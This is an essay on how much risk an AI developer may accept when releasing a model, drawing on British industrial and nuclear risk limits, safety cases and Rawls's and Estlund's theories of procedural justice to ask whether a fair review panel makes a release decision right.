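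Most AI developers avoid the problem by testing for capabilities instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk that often leaves out the circumstances in which people use a model. Two models with identical scores may pose quite different risks if one is released before hospitals and water companies have patched their software and the other after. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but a company still needs some view of the risk to set the threshold.

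*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For a release, the argument might start with test scores, use them to infer what an attacker could do, then estimate how often the safeguards would fail and arrive at an overall level of risk, with evidence at each step. A reader can then see which step is weakest, which is hard to do from a test score alone.

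On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases for training, not release. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. A developer often has to argue about abilities that no earlier model had, without the decades of experience with similar parts that an aircraft engineer can rely on. A safety case for release would face the same difficulty, and would also have to cover what millions of users might do with the model.

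The guidelines include some sensible ways of finding errors. According to 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second staff member writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the training run. But a leader deciding whether to use the veto needs a view of how much risk is too much, and a safety case cannot supply one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with not posing unacceptable risk, so nobody can use a safety case to conclude that a model is safe enough until somebody has said what risk is acceptable.

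Some value judgments also enter earlier, in the estimate. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refused a task during a capability test, the refusal didn't show whether it could do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious and defensible, but it depends on a view about whether overestimating a model's abilities is worse than underestimating them, which the test results cannot settle.

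The severity of a harm raises similar questions. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) point out in *Measuring the right thing* that there are many kinds of safety and that some, such as mental safety, are hard to quantify. Even deaths can be counted in more than one way. HSE noted that a person who dies of a cancer caused by radiation typically loses about 15 years of life, compared with about 35 for an accidental death. One could count the cancer death as 15/35, or about 0.43, of an accidental death. On the same facts, an accident that eventually causes 1,000 fatal cancers is then equivalent to 1,000 accidental deaths if every death counts equally, or to about 430 if deaths are weighted by years of life lost.

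Developers also choose the baseline for judging a model. They often estimate marginal risk, which is how much a model changes the risk relative to a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that their baselines vary. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the annual chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1 per cent in a world without AI, 3 per cent with the models already available, and 3.2 per cent after one more release. The new model adds 0.2 percentage points relative to existing models. If ten developers in turn each add 0.2 points, the total rises by 2 points. Koessler and colleagues saw a further danger in including competitors' expected releases in the baseline, because every company could then justify being reckless by expecting the others to be.

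Once someone has chosen what to count and which baseline to use, the size of the risk depends on the world, not on the procedure used to estimate it. For this half of the release decision, "there is no standard" is accurate only in the sense that nobody can yet measure the risk well. A procedure for estimating risk should be judged, like the rules of evidence in a trial, by how often it leads to the truth.

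### How much risk is acceptable?

Suppose the estimates were perfect, and everyone agreed that a model had a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of causing a thousand deaths. Someone would still have to decide whether its benefits were worth that risk. Is there a right answer?

An independent standard of safe release exists in some cases. If there were never a right answer, a fair vote would make it acceptable to take a 1 in 2 chance of killing a million people for a slightly better spelling checker. Rejecting this does not require a theory of moral facts, since even in Rawls's cake example the independent standard is just what the people sharing the cake consider fair. It is easy to state a test that rules out releasing the spelling checker.

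Cases between the extremes are harder to judge. Other industries' experience is useful here because their regulators have had to set numerical limits on risk. The limits set by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) are unusually well documented. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them.

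HSE began with the risks that workers already accepted. It found that the highest risk of death ordinarily run by substantial groups in any industry was about 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it. HSE made this the limit for workers. It thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower and settled on 1 in 10,000, which happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. At about 1 in a million, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, it thought further improvements were not worth requiring if they cost anything.

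This reasoning is sensible but far from a proof. Miners may accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 because they have no other work nearby, and the factor of ten could as easily have been five or twenty. Michael Barnes, who led the later inquiry into a new station at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept its own figure for general industry and adopted his as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, where it was achievable.

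The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its limit for accidents that kill many people at once on the case of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. HSE had studied the site, and Parliament had discussed the findings. After improvements were made, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) therefore treats an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

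The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British nuclear sites, has a stricter figure for accidents that would kill 100 or more people. The figure appears in ONR's existing targets and in a 2026 consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*.

| What the limit covers | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, British industry | 1 in 1,000 a year | The most that large groups of workers already accepted |
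| Death of a member of the public, British industry | 1 in 10,000 a year | A tenth of the workers' limit |
| Death of a member of the public, new British nuclear station | 1 in 100,000 a year | The Hinkley Point inquiry |
| 50 or more deaths in one accident, major British industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year | The decision on Canvey Island |
| 100 or more deaths from radiation accidents, British nuclear site | 1 in 100,000 a year | ONR's guidance for its inspectors |
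| Failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, United States | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Federal Aviation Administration guidance of 1988 |

Most regulators seem to have done less than HSE to devise their own limits. Koessler and colleagues reviewed limits in several industries and concluded that most regulators had copied theirs from other industries or countries. This may explain why a limit of 1 in a million a year for an individual is so common. Limits for large accidents vary much more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, a British figure for the transport of dangerous substances treats 1 in a million a year as acceptable, while a Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels requires 1 in 100 billion. A risk of 1 in 10 million would be well within the British figure but a hundred times above the level that the Swiss authority considers unacceptable.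 The two figures cover different activities, so they do not directly contradict each other, but it is doubtful that the differences between those activities justify a factor of 100,000.

A spread like this is evidence that authorities disagree, but one of them may have chosen badly, so it doesn't show that every number in between is equally defensible. How HSE reached its figures is better evidence for a permitted range. Its limits for individuals are round powers of ten, and nobody could show that 1 in 10,000 is better than 1 in 8,000. HSE calls them guidelines, to be applied with common sense, and describes the boundaries as the outcome of "much deliberation and negotiation". If Parliament had chosen 1 in 8,000 instead, people exposed to the risk could hardly have complained that the number was wrong, though they could have complained about 1 in 50.

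Considering benefits widens the range. Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators had systematically compared costs and benefits. Maritime regulators are an exception. They calculated aviation's benefit for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. This method would work poorly for AI because much of the good a model might do, such as speeding up basic science, may not appear in its developer's revenue. Some benefits and harms may not be comparable on a single scale.

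The people who benefit may not be the people at risk. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers those who live near it and supplies people further away. Calculating the risks and benefits does not settle what one group owes the other, and HSE ended its account of nuclear safety by leaving Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

The public may also care about things that the numbers omit. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government consulted on a licensing system for adventure activities. The historic risk of death was low, and licensing was normally for things like explosives and nuclear installations, but people still wanted it. HSE thinks this was because society expects an especially high standard of care from organisations that take young people on such activities. A critic could call this an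 expensive reaction to a single tragedy, and would have a point if the same money could have saved more children on the roads. Both positions are reasonable, so it matters that the decision came through a public consultation and a statute.

So none of the four claims alone describes the question of acceptable risk. Some levels of risk are wrong whatever the procedure. Between those and the trivial risks are choices that nobody can rank, and these fit the quasi-pure form. People also disagree about where this range begins and ends, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. When they do, a procedure can give them a reason to accept a limit without showing that the limit is correct.

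### Seventy deaths a year

Even a limit that everybody accepts may be a limit on the wrong thing. Take a country of 70 million people, about the size of the United Kingdom, and two activities. The first exposes each resident to a 1 in a million chance of death every year, independently of everybody else. The expected number of deaths is

70,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 70 a year.

The other activity is harmless in most years but has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 700,000 people. The expected number is

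700,000 × 1/10,000 = 70 a year.

The two activities also pose the same risk to any one resident. If every resident is equally likely to be among the disaster's victims, each has a 1 in 100 chance of being one when it happens. Her annual risk is therefore 1/10,000 × 1/100, or 1 in a million. For both activities, this is a hundredth of HSE's limit for the public and at the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

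A limit on individual risk cannot distinguish the scattered risk from the disaster because it concerns one person's chance of dying, whether or not others die at the same time. The scattered risk causes close to 70 deaths almost every year, rarely fewer than 45 or more than 95. The disaster causes 700,000 deaths in one year out of 10,000, on average, and none in the rest. HSE warned in its nuclear report that the risk to an individual is not an adequate measure of the total. Regulators call the risk of many people dying together societal risk and limit it separately. The regulator of rocket launches considers both individual and societal risk, according to the British government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*.

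The two activities would be treated differently under ONR's figures, because a 1 in 10,000 chance of 700,000 deaths is ten times its level of 1 in 100,000 for accidents with at least 100 deaths. HSE intended the Canvey Island figure of 1 in 5,000 for accidents with about 50 deaths. Read literally, the rule would permit the disaster, since 1 in 10,000 is less frequent, but HSE mentions techniques for extending the figure to other numbers of deaths. If the tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the deaths rise, an accident with 700,000 deaths, 14,000 times as many, should happen no more than once in 5,000 × 14,000 = 70 million years, which makes the disaster 7,000 times too likely. Both rules are for single industrial sites, so they would not transfer directly to a model that people use everywhere, but they show how much the result depends on whether a limit takes account of deaths that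 happen together.

Even people who count every death equally, and so object to treating the disaster as worse, have good reasons to set a stricter limit for it. A disaster that killed 700,000 people would also overwhelm hospitals and might bring down institutions on which the survivors depend. The scattered deaths provide evidence every year, which people can use to make the activity safer, whereas there may be no clear evidence about the disaster until it happens.

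Frontier developers test mostly for disastrous harms. Deaths from bad medical advice to scattered users would show up in statistics, but an engineered pandemic would not until it had begun. The number of people exposed also matters. Koessler and colleagues suggest that limits for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, since companies offer their models globally. If each of 8 billion people faces a 1 in a million risk of death per year, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model posed a negligible risk to any given person and still omit most of what a regulator needs to know.

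### Could someone simply write a standard?

A straightforward reply to much of this is that the standard is missing only because nobody has written it. Nuclear power also once seemed unsuitable for public limits. HSE recalls that many experts thought the figures too uncertain and too hard for most people to understand, but Britain then published them.

ONR's draft principles show how detailed such a standard can be. They sort nuclear accidents into classes by the radiation dose that a person outside the site would receive, and set an upper level for the yearly frequency of each class. The level is once a year for accidents causing a dose of 0.1 to 1 millisievert. It falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in dose, down to 1 in 10,000 a year for doses above 1,000 millisieverts. The levels have no legal force, but they help inspectors decide where to look and when to consider enforcement.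 A similar scheme for AI could sort harms by the number of deaths or the cost of the damage and give each class a maximum annual probability.

Several recent proposals move partly in this direction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework at 7 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. It recommended that the company state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, separately from the indicators it uses to monitor risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards and for common measurements.

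OpenAI made a more specific proposal at the end of November. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a series of limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to judge when a model has reached a limit. It leaves open where the first limit should be and what a developer would have to do to pass it. Common limits would reduce the pressure to keep up with less careful rivals. But perplexity is less directly related to harm than the capabilities companies already test for, so setting such a limit would still require a judgment about how much risk is acceptable.

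Martino Lena thinks it overly optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards when the technology changes so fast. She would rather have the EU's AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make value judgments, so that outsiders could compare and challenge them. Her objection is strong against fixed tests and lists of safeguards, which can be out of date within months, but weaker against a limit on harm. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a thousand deaths means the same thing whatever model causes it, and Koessler and colleagues count this durability among the advantages of risk thresholds. Another advantage is that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to rationalize a model's risk once the model is ready to sell.

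A number adopted in this way would be an independent standard for each later release, because regulators would have set it before the release decision and separately from it. A release above the limit would be wrong however carefully the company had deliberated. But the people who chose the number would have had no comparable standard for choosing within the permitted range. Writing the standard therefore moves the quasi-pure choice from the single release to the general rule, much as Rawls's delegates settle a constitution before anyone proposes a law. This is an improvement, because people can set a general limit without knowing whose product it will stop.

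A risk limit does not solve the problem of measurement. Suppose the limit for a biological attack is 1 in 100,000 a year, somebody makes one serious attempt each year, and the estimates are those of the five-step example. The model's risk is then exactly at the limit on the best estimate, 32 times the limit on the most pessimistic, and one thirty-second of it on the most optimistic. ONR tells its inspectors to expect best estimates, or reasonably conservative assumptions where best estimates are impractical. For AI, where estimates are much rougher, Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. If regulators wanted to apply a risk limit directly, they would have to specify which estimate to compare with it. Otherwise, the company would choose.

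## Does a release decision meet the conditions of pure procedural justice?

Suppose a company follows every step of its release procedure. A panel studies the tests, hears the objections and approves a new model, based on an estimate that the model has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people. (These figures are invented.) Under pure procedural justice, the approval would be right because a fair panel gave it, just as gamblers' winnings and losses are fair because they result from fair bets. Whether this reasoning applies to the release depends on how closely the company and the people at risk resemble the gamblers in Rawls's example.

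### Could the panel be wrong?

The panel's estimate of the risk can be wrong, so pure procedural justice applies most plausibly to the other half of the decision, which is how much risk to accept.

Suppose the panel knows that the chance is exactly 1 in 50,000, and also knows what good the model will do. Nobody on the panel thinks the risk outrageous or trivial. Some members would accept it, others would insist on 1 in 80,000, and there are no more facts to discover. Rawls faced a similar choice, on a smaller matter, when he defined the least advantaged members of society. He could count everyone with roughly the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. He thought either definition would serve, because at some point philosophical argument can't draw finer distinctions. If arguments about risk have the same limit, neither choice is wrong,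 and an outvoted member who preferred 1 in 80,000 can't show that the majority made a mistake.

This argument is sound as far as it goes. But it assumes that the estimate is correct and that somebody has already excluded the outrageous risks. To see how much depends on those assumptions, suppose that the disaster happens in the first year after release. It could have come about in any of these ways:

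| | Chance the panel believed in | True chance | Expected deaths a year | What the panel got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.02 | Nothing |
| Bad estimate | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 | The size of the risk |
| Bad judgment | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 20 | How much risk to accept |

We can assume that the panel followed its rules in all three cases. In the case of bad luck, the deaths don't show that it decided wrongly, because risks that are worth taking sometimes still harm people. In the case of bad judgment, the panel knew that the release carried a 1 in 50 chance of 1,000 deaths, debated it fairly and voted to accept that risk for a slightly better spelling checker. It is very hard to believe that a fair procedure is enough to make a decision right, because the panel would then have decided rightly in all three cases, and survivors could object only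 that it had broken its rules.

A defender of pure procedural justice might reply that a procedure that could approve the spelling checker can't have been fair. Meshelski gives this reply some support in *Procedural Justice and Affirmative Action*. She argues that in pure procedural justice, injustice spreads in both directions between procedure and result. Cheating makes the result of a game unjust, and a harmful enough result, as in Russian roulette, makes the game itself unjust. A trial, by contrast, can remain fair even if it convicts an innocent person. Meshelski admits that some of Rawls's wording suggests a simpler view, that fairness passes only from the procedure to the result.

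Her reading allows the defender to condemn the spelling checker, but only by judging the result first and then blaming the procedure for it, which requires a standard for judging results. On her reading, a bad estimate also counts too heavily against the procedure. If a careful panel was misled by evidence that nobody could have read better, it is more natural to call the procedure fair and the decision mistaken, as with the trial.

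"The result" can mean several things, which is part of the difficulty. Gardner's *Legal justice and ludic fairness* makes this point about tennis. When an umpire calls a foot fault, the call is part of the procedure by which a player loses the point, but it is also the result of an earlier procedure, in which the umpire may have relied on a line judge or a computer. Similarly, the panel's approval of a release is the result of its review and also a step towards whatever then happens to other people. A company that defends its process usually means that it reached the approval fairly, while somebody who lost a relative in the disaster is asking about what happened after the approval.

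After a disaster, outsiders may not know whether the cause was bad luck or a bad estimate, but they have learned something. Suppose that before the release they were 99 per cent sure of the panel's figure and gave a 1 per cent chance to the true figure being 1 in 50. The disaster was 1,000 times more likely if the true figure was 1 in 50, so the probability that the panel was wrong is now

(0.01 × 1/50) / (0.01 × 1/50 + 0.99 × 1/50,000) ≈ 0.91.

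A long losing streak can likewise be good evidence that somebody loaded the die, which would be a fault in the play. The panel's estimate, however, can be badly wrong even if the panel did nothing wrong in its work.

### Whose bet is it?

The gamblers bet voluntarily. People who use a model have at least chosen to, though they may know little about what others can do with it. Dana has never used the model, but she dies in hospital after attackers use it to disable the hospital's computers.

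The company might argue that Dana accepted such risks by enjoying the benefits of modern technology, perhaps including a drug that an AI model helped to discover. This argument is weak because she couldn't refuse either the benefits or the risks. The company could find a better reply in Rawls's own theory. Nobody enters society voluntarily, yet he treated the distribution of income in a just society as a matter of pure procedural justice, so voluntary entry can't be essential to every pure case. For income, just institutions take the place of the gamblers' consent. If the company can't show that Dana consented, it would have to show that something comparable protected her.

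Fair bets also have an expected gain of zero for each player. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country has 10 million people, of whom 2 million use the model. Each user gains £50 a year from it. Everyone, user or not, has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing £20,000 because of it, which is an expected loss of £2. The yearly balance is then

- for a user, 50 − 2 = £48;
- for anyone else, 0 − 2 = −£2;
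- for the whole country, (2,000,000 × 48) − (8,000,000 × 2) = £80 million.

The release looks excellent in total, but 8 million people can each expect to lose £2 a year. The company could compensate them for £16 million a year and leave most of the gain intact. They might also benefit without compensation. If the model makes medicines cheaper and saves each non-user £5 a year, they come out £3 ahead. Their expected gain is then not zero, but that doesn't matter, because the condition is meant to stop some players from profiting at the expense of others.

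So a release could meet this condition, at least for financial losses. Deciding what payment would balance a chance of dying is much harder, and Dana has not agreed to accept that risk for money.

Rawls mentions in passing that the gamblers' final holdings add up to what they had at the start. A gambler can lose only the coins she brought, and whatever she loses, another player wins. Neither is true of a release. Suppose a company worth £10 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £500 billion of damage. If the damage occurs, the company goes bankrupt after paying the first £10 billion, and the other £490 billion falls on people who staked nothing. The company's expected loss is therefore £10 million, and theirs is £490 million. If the release earns the company £100 million and benefits nobody else, the company can expect to gain £90 million, even though everyone together,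 including the company, can expect to lose £400 million. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but only up to the amount that insurers could pay.

The years of life that Dana loses don't go to anybody else either. Gardner thinks losses of this kind limit any comparison with games. A player who loses a game is worse off in relation to its rules, and we can teach a crying child that it is only a game. We shouldn't teach the child that when a parent goes to jail, because going to jail is terrible for people as people. He also asks whether a game of chicken on the motorway is a just way to admit youngsters to a group. Most of us would say no, even if all of them took part willingly and obeyed every rule. High enough stakes can therefore make a procedure objectionable even when it meets the other conditions.

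The remaining conditions are honest play and a fair background. Meshelski describes a distinction between procedural and background fairness that the political philosopher Brian Barry drew before Rawls wrote his book. A race has procedural fairness if nobody gets a head start, but it lacks background fairness if it sets a child against a professional athlete. Rawls's pure form of procedural justice requires both. A company that appoints the panel, writes its rules and supplies all its evidence has something like the athlete's advantage, even if nobody cheats by, for example, hiding a test result.

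### Approval that nobody gave

Now suppose the launch date is close and the company skips the panel. When journalists ask about this, the company says that any competent panel would have approved the model.

Rawls ruled out the claim that a result is fair because a fair procedure *could* have led to it. The company makes the stronger claim that the procedure *would* have led to this result, and the answer to that depends on what the panel had to decide. If the panel only had to check that the model scored below 60 per cent on a test, and the model scored 40, we can be confident about what the panel would have found. But we can be confident only because the score is a standard that doesn't depend on the panel. The case is therefore not one of pure procedural justice, and the missing review is a lapse in checking.

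If the panel had to decide how much risk to accept, there is no such standard to consult. Its members might have asked for another month of tests, been persuaded by one stubborn colleague, or approved a weaker version. We can't know what they would have decided, just as we can't know who would have won a game that no one played. The political theorist Robert Taylor, whose reading of Rawls Meshelski disputes, similarly argued that we can't give people the jobs they would have obtained in a fair search, because we don't know whom a fair search would have selected.

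So an appeal to a hypothetical review can succeed only where pure procedural justice doesn't apply. A real review that finishes after the decision has a related problem, because the decision can't be its outcome. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, outside reviewers may send their comments after the company has decided. These comments are still worth having because they can expose a mistake and lead the company to withdraw a model.

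A follower of Rawls can consistently object to hypothetical procedures, even though the original position is one. The people in it know nothing about their own circumstances, so they have no particular interests to bargain over, and any reader can work through their reasoning and check it. A release panel consists of particular people weighing particular evidence, so no one can reproduce its deliberations by reasoning alone.

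### Who has a complaint?

Carla, who lost most of her coins in fair bets, has no complaint about the result. But an innocent man convicted after a fair trial can object to the verdict without accusing the judge, the jury or the police of anything, because he didn't commit the crime. If he can prove this, the court should set him free.

The difference between them gives a test for the pure form. If people can state a good complaint about a result without alleging any fault in the procedure or its background, there must be some independent standard for the result. Carla has no such complaint, but Dana's family does if the panel put the chance at 1 in 50,000 when it was 1 in 50. Like the convicted man, they may accept that everyone acted in good faith and still insist that the decision was wrong. They can also complain in this way if the panel knowingly accepted an outrageous risk.

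If the panel's estimate was right and the risk was reasonable, the family's position is closer to Carla's. They may think the limit should have been 1 in 80,000, but they can't show this. They may still have a claim to compensation, since Dana died from a risk that other people took largely for their own benefit. That claim doesn't imply that the panel made a mistake.

Even then, the family can ask what right the panel had to decide about Dana at all. Carla and the convicted man can't make this complaint, because Carla chose to play and the convicted man was before a court with authority to try him. *The Globalization of What?* (Poama 2012) retells a story that the legal philosopher Antony Duff used to illustrate this kind of complaint. Some neighbours, worried about the decline of marital fidelity, decide to put local adulterers on trial. Duff imagines himself as the accused. He might admit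 the adultery and that he owes his wife an explanation, but object that it is none of the neighbours' business. Allowing him a lawyer and an appeal would not give them the right to try him.

Unlike the neighbours, the company has a right to make decisions about its own product. But this doesn't obviously give it the right to decide what risks Dana should bear, and it can't obtain that right by running its meetings well.

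### Nelson on entitlement

Duff's story also raises the question of whether the final piles of coins are fair because the game was fair, or because the players owned their coins and agreed to stake them. The philosopher William Nelson took the second view in "The Very Idea of Pure Procedural Justice" (1980). According to Meshelski, who disagrees with him, Nelson claimed that pure procedural justice can be understood entirely in terms of entitlement. On this view, Ana may keep her 220 coins because Ben and Carla had a right to give theirs away and did so on agreed terms, and the game matters only as the way they transferred them.

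If Nelson is right, pure procedural justice does little to help a company that releases a dangerous model. A fair procedure makes an outcome just only if its participants were entitled to stake what they did, and nobody on the panel was entitled to stake Dana's life.

A good reply to Nelson's general claim is that a fair procedure can create an entitlement. Suppose two people find an abandoned boat that they can't share, and they draw lots for it. The winner now has a better claim to the boat, though neither had a claim to transfer. But this example gives the company little support. Dana's safety, unlike the boat, already belonged to her, and she had no chance of winning anything in the company's procedure, while each finder had an equal chance of getting the boat.

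### Poama on trials

Poama tells the story of the neighbours as part of a wider argument that criminal justice can't be purely procedural. He is arguing against the legal scholar David Luban, who thought that international criminal tribunals have shaky political authority but can earn legitimacy through the evident fairness of their procedures and punishments. The prosecutors at the first Nuremberg trial worried that acquittals would discredit it. In Luban's view, the three acquittals were the best thing that could have happened, because they proved that it was not a show trial.

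Poama answers that rules of criminal procedure are justified by their purpose, which is to convict the guilty, acquit the innocent and punish in proportion to the offence, so following them can't make a verdict correct. He adds that the rules of international trials are still unsettled, so it is unclear which of them are supposed to justify the verdicts. The Nuremberg procedures seemed essentially fair in the 1940s but now seem minimal, since defendants had no right to silence and no appeal. AI companies rewrite their frameworks far more often than courts change their rules, so this objection applies at least as strongly to those frameworks.

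He also claims, more ambitiously, that pure procedures can justify general principles, as in the original position, but never a particular judgment. He reasons that a judgment belongs to an institution with a purpose, and that the purpose always supplies a standard. If this were true, no release decision could be purely procedural.

This goes too far, because Rawls's main illustration of pure procedural justice, the outcome of an evening's betting, is a particular result. An institution's purpose can also leave several options equally good, as when the panel chooses between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 80,000 as the acceptable level of risk. Poama's narrower argument about trials is much stronger, but it depends on there being a fact about guilt. It therefore applies to the panel's estimate of the risk, but applies to the choice of an acceptable level only when a level is plainly too high.

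Luban could also reply that he was explaining why people should accept a tribunal's authority, which doesn't depend on every verdict being correct. But in the passage Poama quotes, Luban writes that the tribunals' "rightness depends on their fairness", so he seems to have been trying to explain both their authority and their rightness.

Poama still sees value in procedures. When a court has followed known steps, other people can reconstruct how it reached its verdict, find where it went wrong and sometimes correct the error. He calls a verdict reached properly "not unjustified", though it may still be wrong. The panel's records could plausibly serve the same purpose for a release, since investigators could use them to learn whether the panel had a bad estimate and where it came from.

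### Is a single release too small?

Another objection is that Rawls never meant pure procedural justice to apply to decisions of this kind. He applied it to shares of income under just institutions, and he warned against judging single transactions in isolation. He thought that nobody can judge those shares without considering what people did in good faith in response to the expectations the system created.

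A company might find this convenient, since it seems to discourage outsiders from examining any single release. But Rawls was writing about gains and losses in the course of cooperation, such as a shopkeeper losing customers to a rival. A release that may kill people is more like poisoning a well, and Rawls did not suggest that people must look at the whole economy before objecting to that.

A company can't justify its transactions one by one if single transactions can't be judged in isolation. In *Procedure-Based Substantive Equality*, Oba explains why fair dealing is not enough. Rawls's later work described "pure *background* procedural justice", in which Oba finds three components: rules for transactions, institutions that keep the background fair, and periodic adjustments. The adjustments are needed because many fair transactions can together produce an unfair situation that nobody intended.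 Rawls's example was the draft in professional sports, which gives the weakest teams of one season the first choice of new players for the next. Without it, strong teams could grow stronger every year even if nobody cheated. Rawls contrasted this view with those of John Locke and Robert Nozick, who, as Oba describes them, looked mainly at whether the starting point and each later agreement were fair.

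A company that defends a release by pointing to its own review is arguing as Locke and Nozick do. Suppose a country can tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster from all AI models combined, and each new model adds 1 in 10,000. If ten careful companies each release one model, the total reaches the limit. An eleventh company's release then takes the country over the limit, even though that company applied the same rule just as carefully. To prevent this, someone would have had to track the total risk and tighten the rule as it rose, which is the kind of adjustment Rawls thought a fair system needs.

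The objection of scope still allows pure procedural justice in some settings smaller than a whole society, such as a betting game. It also allows a single release to be fair because of the system around it. If just institutions set the rules, compensated people like Dana and adjusted the limits, a company that followed the rules could claim some of their fairness for its decision. But Rawls had in mind the institutions of one society, whose members live under the same constitution. Companies offer their models across borders, and Dana may live in a country that had no part in making the rules and whose courts the company can ignore.

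## If only fairness counts, why not toss a coin?

A company could decide each release by tossing a coin, releasing the model on heads and withholding it on tails. With a balanced coin, no executive could rig the result and no department would have more say than another. But if a released model killed people, nobody would accept the fairness of the toss as a justification. The American philosopher David Estlund has used this kind of example since the 1990s to argue that fair voting alone can't make democratic laws legitimate. If he is right, a fair process alone can't justify releasing a model either.

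### Estlund's objection

In *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, Estlund (1997) argues against the view that a law binds the people who voted against it simply because the vote was fair. Tossing a coin to choose between two proposals is also fair, and Estlund remarks that "nothing could be fairer". If fairness were the whole point of voting, a coin toss would do as well as an election and would save the cost of the campaign. Hardly anyone would run a country that way, so voting must have some other advantage. Estlund thinks it is that people's views contain some intelligence, and voting, unlike a coin toss, makes use of it.

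Adding a fair discussion doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a release panel studies the tests for a month, gives every member equal time to speak, and then tosses a coin between the options that still have supporters. Every stage is fair, but the procedure is absurd, because the final choice between those options doesn't depend on anything the panel learned.

*Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2008) defines a procedure as completely fair if changing any feature of the people involved, including what they want, would leave the result the same. A coin toss passes this test. A majority vote passes only part of it, because it ignores who cast each vote but responds to the votes themselves, so it is less fair than a coin toss. Estlund doesn't mean this as a criticism of voting, because he doesn't think more fairness is always better. A father who saves his own son from drowning instead of the stranger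 beside him hasn't done anything unfair, even though he didn't use a fair procedure.

To explain when fairness does matter, Estlund imagines a group of people on an island who are wondering whether to hike to the other side. If they all know that the hike is a good idea, they just go. If they don't know but all trust the same expert, the expert can decide. Without such an expert, they may still agree to send scouts. They have reason to fall back on a procedure whose sole merit is that it favours nobody only when they can't agree on any way of finding a good answer. A company that tossed a coin over a release would be giving up too early, because it can still gather evidence, as the scouts would, for instance by testing the model or offering it to a few users first.

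The political philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that anyone who wants an equal share of something must also want more of it. People who want equal influence would then want everyone to have as much as possible, and a coin toss gives them none. Estlund (2009), in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality*, replies with the example of three friends choosing a film. They may be content with a random choice, yet each would insist on an equal vote if they voted. So people can care about having equal influence without caring how much they have. It is less clear that Dana, the hospital patient who never used the model, would feel the same about a decision that could kill her.

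### Legitimate mistakes

Estlund calls his view epistemic proceduralism, "epistemic" meaning to do with knowledge. On this view, a legitimate procedure must tend to find right answers better than a random choice would, and all reasonable people must be able to accept that it does. It must also be the most accurate of the procedures they could accept, or close to it. Unreasonable objections don't count, so someone who rejects a procedure because he thinks his race should rule the others can't block it.

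Estlund (2009) takes the jury trial as his model in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*. On his account, a jailer who privately believes that a prisoner is innocent still has a duty not to free him, and other people have a duty not to punish a defendant whom the jury has acquitted. Verdicts have this force partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion among jurors make trials fairly good at finding the truth. If courts convicted at random, it is hard to see why a jailer should take much notice of the verdict. But when trials are accurate enough, people have reason, within limits, to respect mistaken verdicts too.

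If a decision were legitimate only when it was correct, everyone who thought it mistaken would also deny its legitimacy, and the procedure would settle nothing. The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau avoided this by asking outvoted citizens to conclude that they had been wrong. Estlund, like Rawls, asks them only to comply.

Suppose a public body reviews releases well. If it refuses to approve a model, the company shouldn't release it, even if the company's engineers are sure the body has made a mistake. If it approves a model that a scientist thinks is too dangerous, she can say so publicly, but she shouldn't sabotage the company's servers.

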